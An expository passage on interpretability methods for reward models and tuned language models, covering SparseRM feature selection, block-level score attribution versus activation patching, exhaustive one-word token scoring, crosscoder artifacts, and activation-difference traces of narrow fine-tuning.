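*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, and keeps the 128 features with the largest gap in each direction. A feature active in 30% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses has a gap of 0.10, however strongly it is active. A feature active in 0.5% of rejected responses and no preferred ones has a gap of 0.005 and may not be kept, even though annotators rejected every response in which it was active.

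SparseRM then passes measurements along the 256 chosen directions through a small nonlinear network. It predicted preferences well from about 1,000 labelled examples, but the effect of one measurement depends on the others. Each direction therefore has a slope that varies from response to response instead of a single weight.

### Splitting a score among the network's components

An ordinary reward model has no built-in names, but an analyst can still ask which parts of it produce the score. These models are transformers, which build their final vector by addition. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

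*reward-lens*, a software library for reward models (Nadaf, 2026), uses this structure. It takes the dot product of each block's output with the value head's weights to get that block's contribution, and the contributions add up to the score. Rotation does not change them. A normalising step before the value head rescales the whole vector, so the split is exact only once the scaling factor is fixed for a given response. The contributions are in units of reward, but they belong to blocks of the network rather than to features such as hedging.

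Nadaf applied the library to ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, each with 32 layers, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In Skywork, the score difference between the two responses typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through, with much more variation. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of pairs. By default, the library replaces ArmoRM's prompt-specific weights with a plain average of its 19 rating directions, so the ArmoRM results may not describe the model's actual score.

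A large contribution does not show that the score depends on the block. Activation patching tests this more directly. The analyst runs the reward model on the preferred response, replaces one block's output with its output for the rejected response, and measures how much the score changes. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the two methods picked entirely different blocks:

| Rank | Largest contributions | Largest effects of patching |
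|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last MLP: 5.60 | First MLP: 30.31 |
| 2 | Second-last MLP: 1.90 | Second MLP: 11.53 |
| 3 | Third-last MLP: 0.91 | First attention block: 6.09 |

Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Each average comes from only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Treating each block as an observation gives small p-values for some pairs, but doesn't show how the correlation varies across pairs.

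Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths make up for the loss of a late MLP, but nothing downstream can make up for the loss of an early layer. Redundancy cannot explain the near-zero patching effect of the last MLP, because only the normalising step and the value head come after it, so no other block can respond to the change. A simpler possibility is that the last MLP contributes almost equally to both responses. If it added 5.6 to one response's score and 5.5 to the other's, its contribution would be large, but swapping its output would change the score by only 0.1.

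The patching results have problems too. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31, but the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness was only 6.4. The two responses have different words in the same positions, so inserting early activations from one into the other creates a combination that no real text would produce. Some of the effect probably comes from the reward model handling this mixture badly.

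Nadaf also looked for directions tied to named concepts by comparing activations for texts with more and less of each concept. Adding the agreement direction to Skywork's activations raised the score linearly, by about 1.0 per unit. The slopes for confidence and hedging were +0.77 and +0.71. Since hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence, the two directions probably share something else, such as general fluency.

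The slopes also add little information beyond the cosine of the angle between each concept's direction and the value head's weights. For all six concepts, the slope is 2.8 to 3.0 times that cosine, as expected if the direction enters at or near the last layer, where any direction produces a straight line. When Nadaf compared confident and less confident versions of actual text, Skywork scored the confident ones lower. This test used only two pairs, but it suggests that a concept direction's name may be unreliable until the direction has been checked against edited text.

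### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided the problem of unnamed coordinates by studying the models' scores instead of their internals. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. The comparison of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models described earlier used similar one-word scores.

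An exhaustive search can find things that nobody thought to test. In a two-billion-parameter model based on Gemma, "LOVE" scored 4.56, close to the top. The word "pathologist" scored −9.25, almost the same as "massacres", which put it near the bottom, among slurs and words for violence. Christian and colleagues also found low scores for references to some identity groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that training against harmful text may have unintentionally caused this. If so, these scores are confounded in the same way that feature weights can be, because hateful text often names the groups it attacks.

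The rankings differed markedly between models, even those from the same developer. The models tended to overvalue frequent tokens, which fits the preference for likely text described earlier. They also made finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones, and making the question negative reversed this pattern.

When Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities of tuned language models instead, common words such as "The" and "A" dominated, as expected when the reference model's log-probabilities are not subtracted.

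Token search requires only a score for each text, so it works on a reward model whose parameters are secret. But it cannot show how much each feature contributes to a score, and one-word answers are rare in preference data. Llama's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search for longer answers, which requires access to the network.

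### Why parameter differences are not coefficients

A tuned language model has no value head. The differences between its parameters and the reference model's can't be read as coefficients, because different parameter changes can produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a = 2 and b = 0.5, outputs its input unchanged. Tuning could raise the output to 1.8 times the input by changing either b to 0.9 or a to 3.6. The parameter change is +0.4 in the first case and +1.6 in the second.

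In a real network, the effect of a parameter depends on the input text and on billions of other parameters. The log ratio avoids this problem because it compares the models' outputs. Researchers who want to know how tuning produced a shift usually compare the base and tuned models' activations on the same text.

### Crosscoders and false new features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the activations of two models. It computes one set of feature activations for each text and has two directions for each feature, one to reconstruct the base model's activations and one to reconstruct the tuned model's. If the base model's direction is near zero in length, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model.

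In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer and found that many such features are false. The original crosscoder method penalises the lengths of the directions to keep the number of active features small, and this penalty causes two errors.

The crosscoder's penalty on the length of each direction can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.4 times the length of each direction. The best lengths are then 0.8 for the chat model and exactly zero for the base model. The concept looks new in the chat model, although tuning only made it five times as strong.

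The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicate features. It is the same for one shared feature as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activations. The crosscoder can therefore represent one concept with two features, and an analyst who sees only the chat-only feature will think tuning created the concept.

Minder and colleagues detect both errors by finding the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best explains the base model's activations. They then divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. In the example above, the multiples are 0.25 and 1.25, so the ratio is 0.2, the correct relative strength. Most of the 3,176 features that the original method labelled chat-only failed such tests.

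They fix this by dropping the penalty on length and keeping only the most active features in each batch of text. Most of the chat-only features this version finds are genuine, and many have triggers that are easy to interpret. One is strongly active for "When were you scared?" but much less so for "When are people scared?". Another is active when the user makes a false statement, and several are active for different kinds of requests that the chat model refuses.

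To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence from the chat model's real output. Over the second to tenth tokens of a response, adding the half of the features ranked most specific to the chat model cut the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half.

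Using the crosscoder's full description of the chat model cut the divergence by 78% over those early tokens but by only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder missed was at least as useful as the part it captured. A list of named features can therefore leave out much of what tuning changed.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Minder and colleagues cannot tell whether tuning created a feature or made an existing one respond to different text. Because they compared the chat model with the raw base model, a chat-only feature could come from supervised fine-tuning and be unrelated to a reward.

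### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original is sometimes enough to identify what the model was fine-tuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for which Minder is also the corresponding author, examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow datasets. The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

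They translated these averages into words, and also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". A model trained on risky financial advice, asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist while the averages were being added, pitched high-growth stocks instead. A GPT-5 agent given these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

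The difference appears on text unrelated to the training, so it resembles a change in a regression's intercept more than a coefficient on a feature. It can identify a topic without showing which responses on it the training favoured. These models also learned from example datasets, without a KL-penalised reward.

The researchers suspect the trace comes from overfitting to an idea that every training example shares. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes made the intended lesson harder to learn. They warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for chat models, whose training is much more varied and so is unlikely to leave equally clear traces.

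### Connecting a feature to a reward weight

To connect an internal feature with a reward weight, an analyst has to change the behaviour that the reward favours by intervening on the feature. In the four-response example, the reward penalises hedging by 0.4, and with β at 0.5 the log ratio of a hedged response is 0.8 nats lower than that of a direct one. Suppose the analyst uses a crosscoder to find a feature in the tuned model that seems to suppress hedging. If removing the feature shrinks the difference from −0.8 to −0.2 nats on the same pairs of responses, the feature accounts for about three quarters of the shift.

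The analyst should also remove other features of similar size, because damaging any part of the network may disturb its probabilities. Lists and other habits should stay roughly as they were. The analyst can also tune a second model on the same reward without the hedging penalty. If the feature is just as strong in that model and has the same effect on hedging, the penalty did not produce it.

Zhang and colleagues edited a reward weight but did not train a language model on the result. Minder and colleagues altered features of a chat model but did not measure a reward. Nadaf lists as an open question whether a change to a value head carries over to a model tuned against that head. Even if an intervention succeeded, the length of a crosscoder direction would still not be a reward weight, and the analyst would have to calculate the weight from the log ratios.
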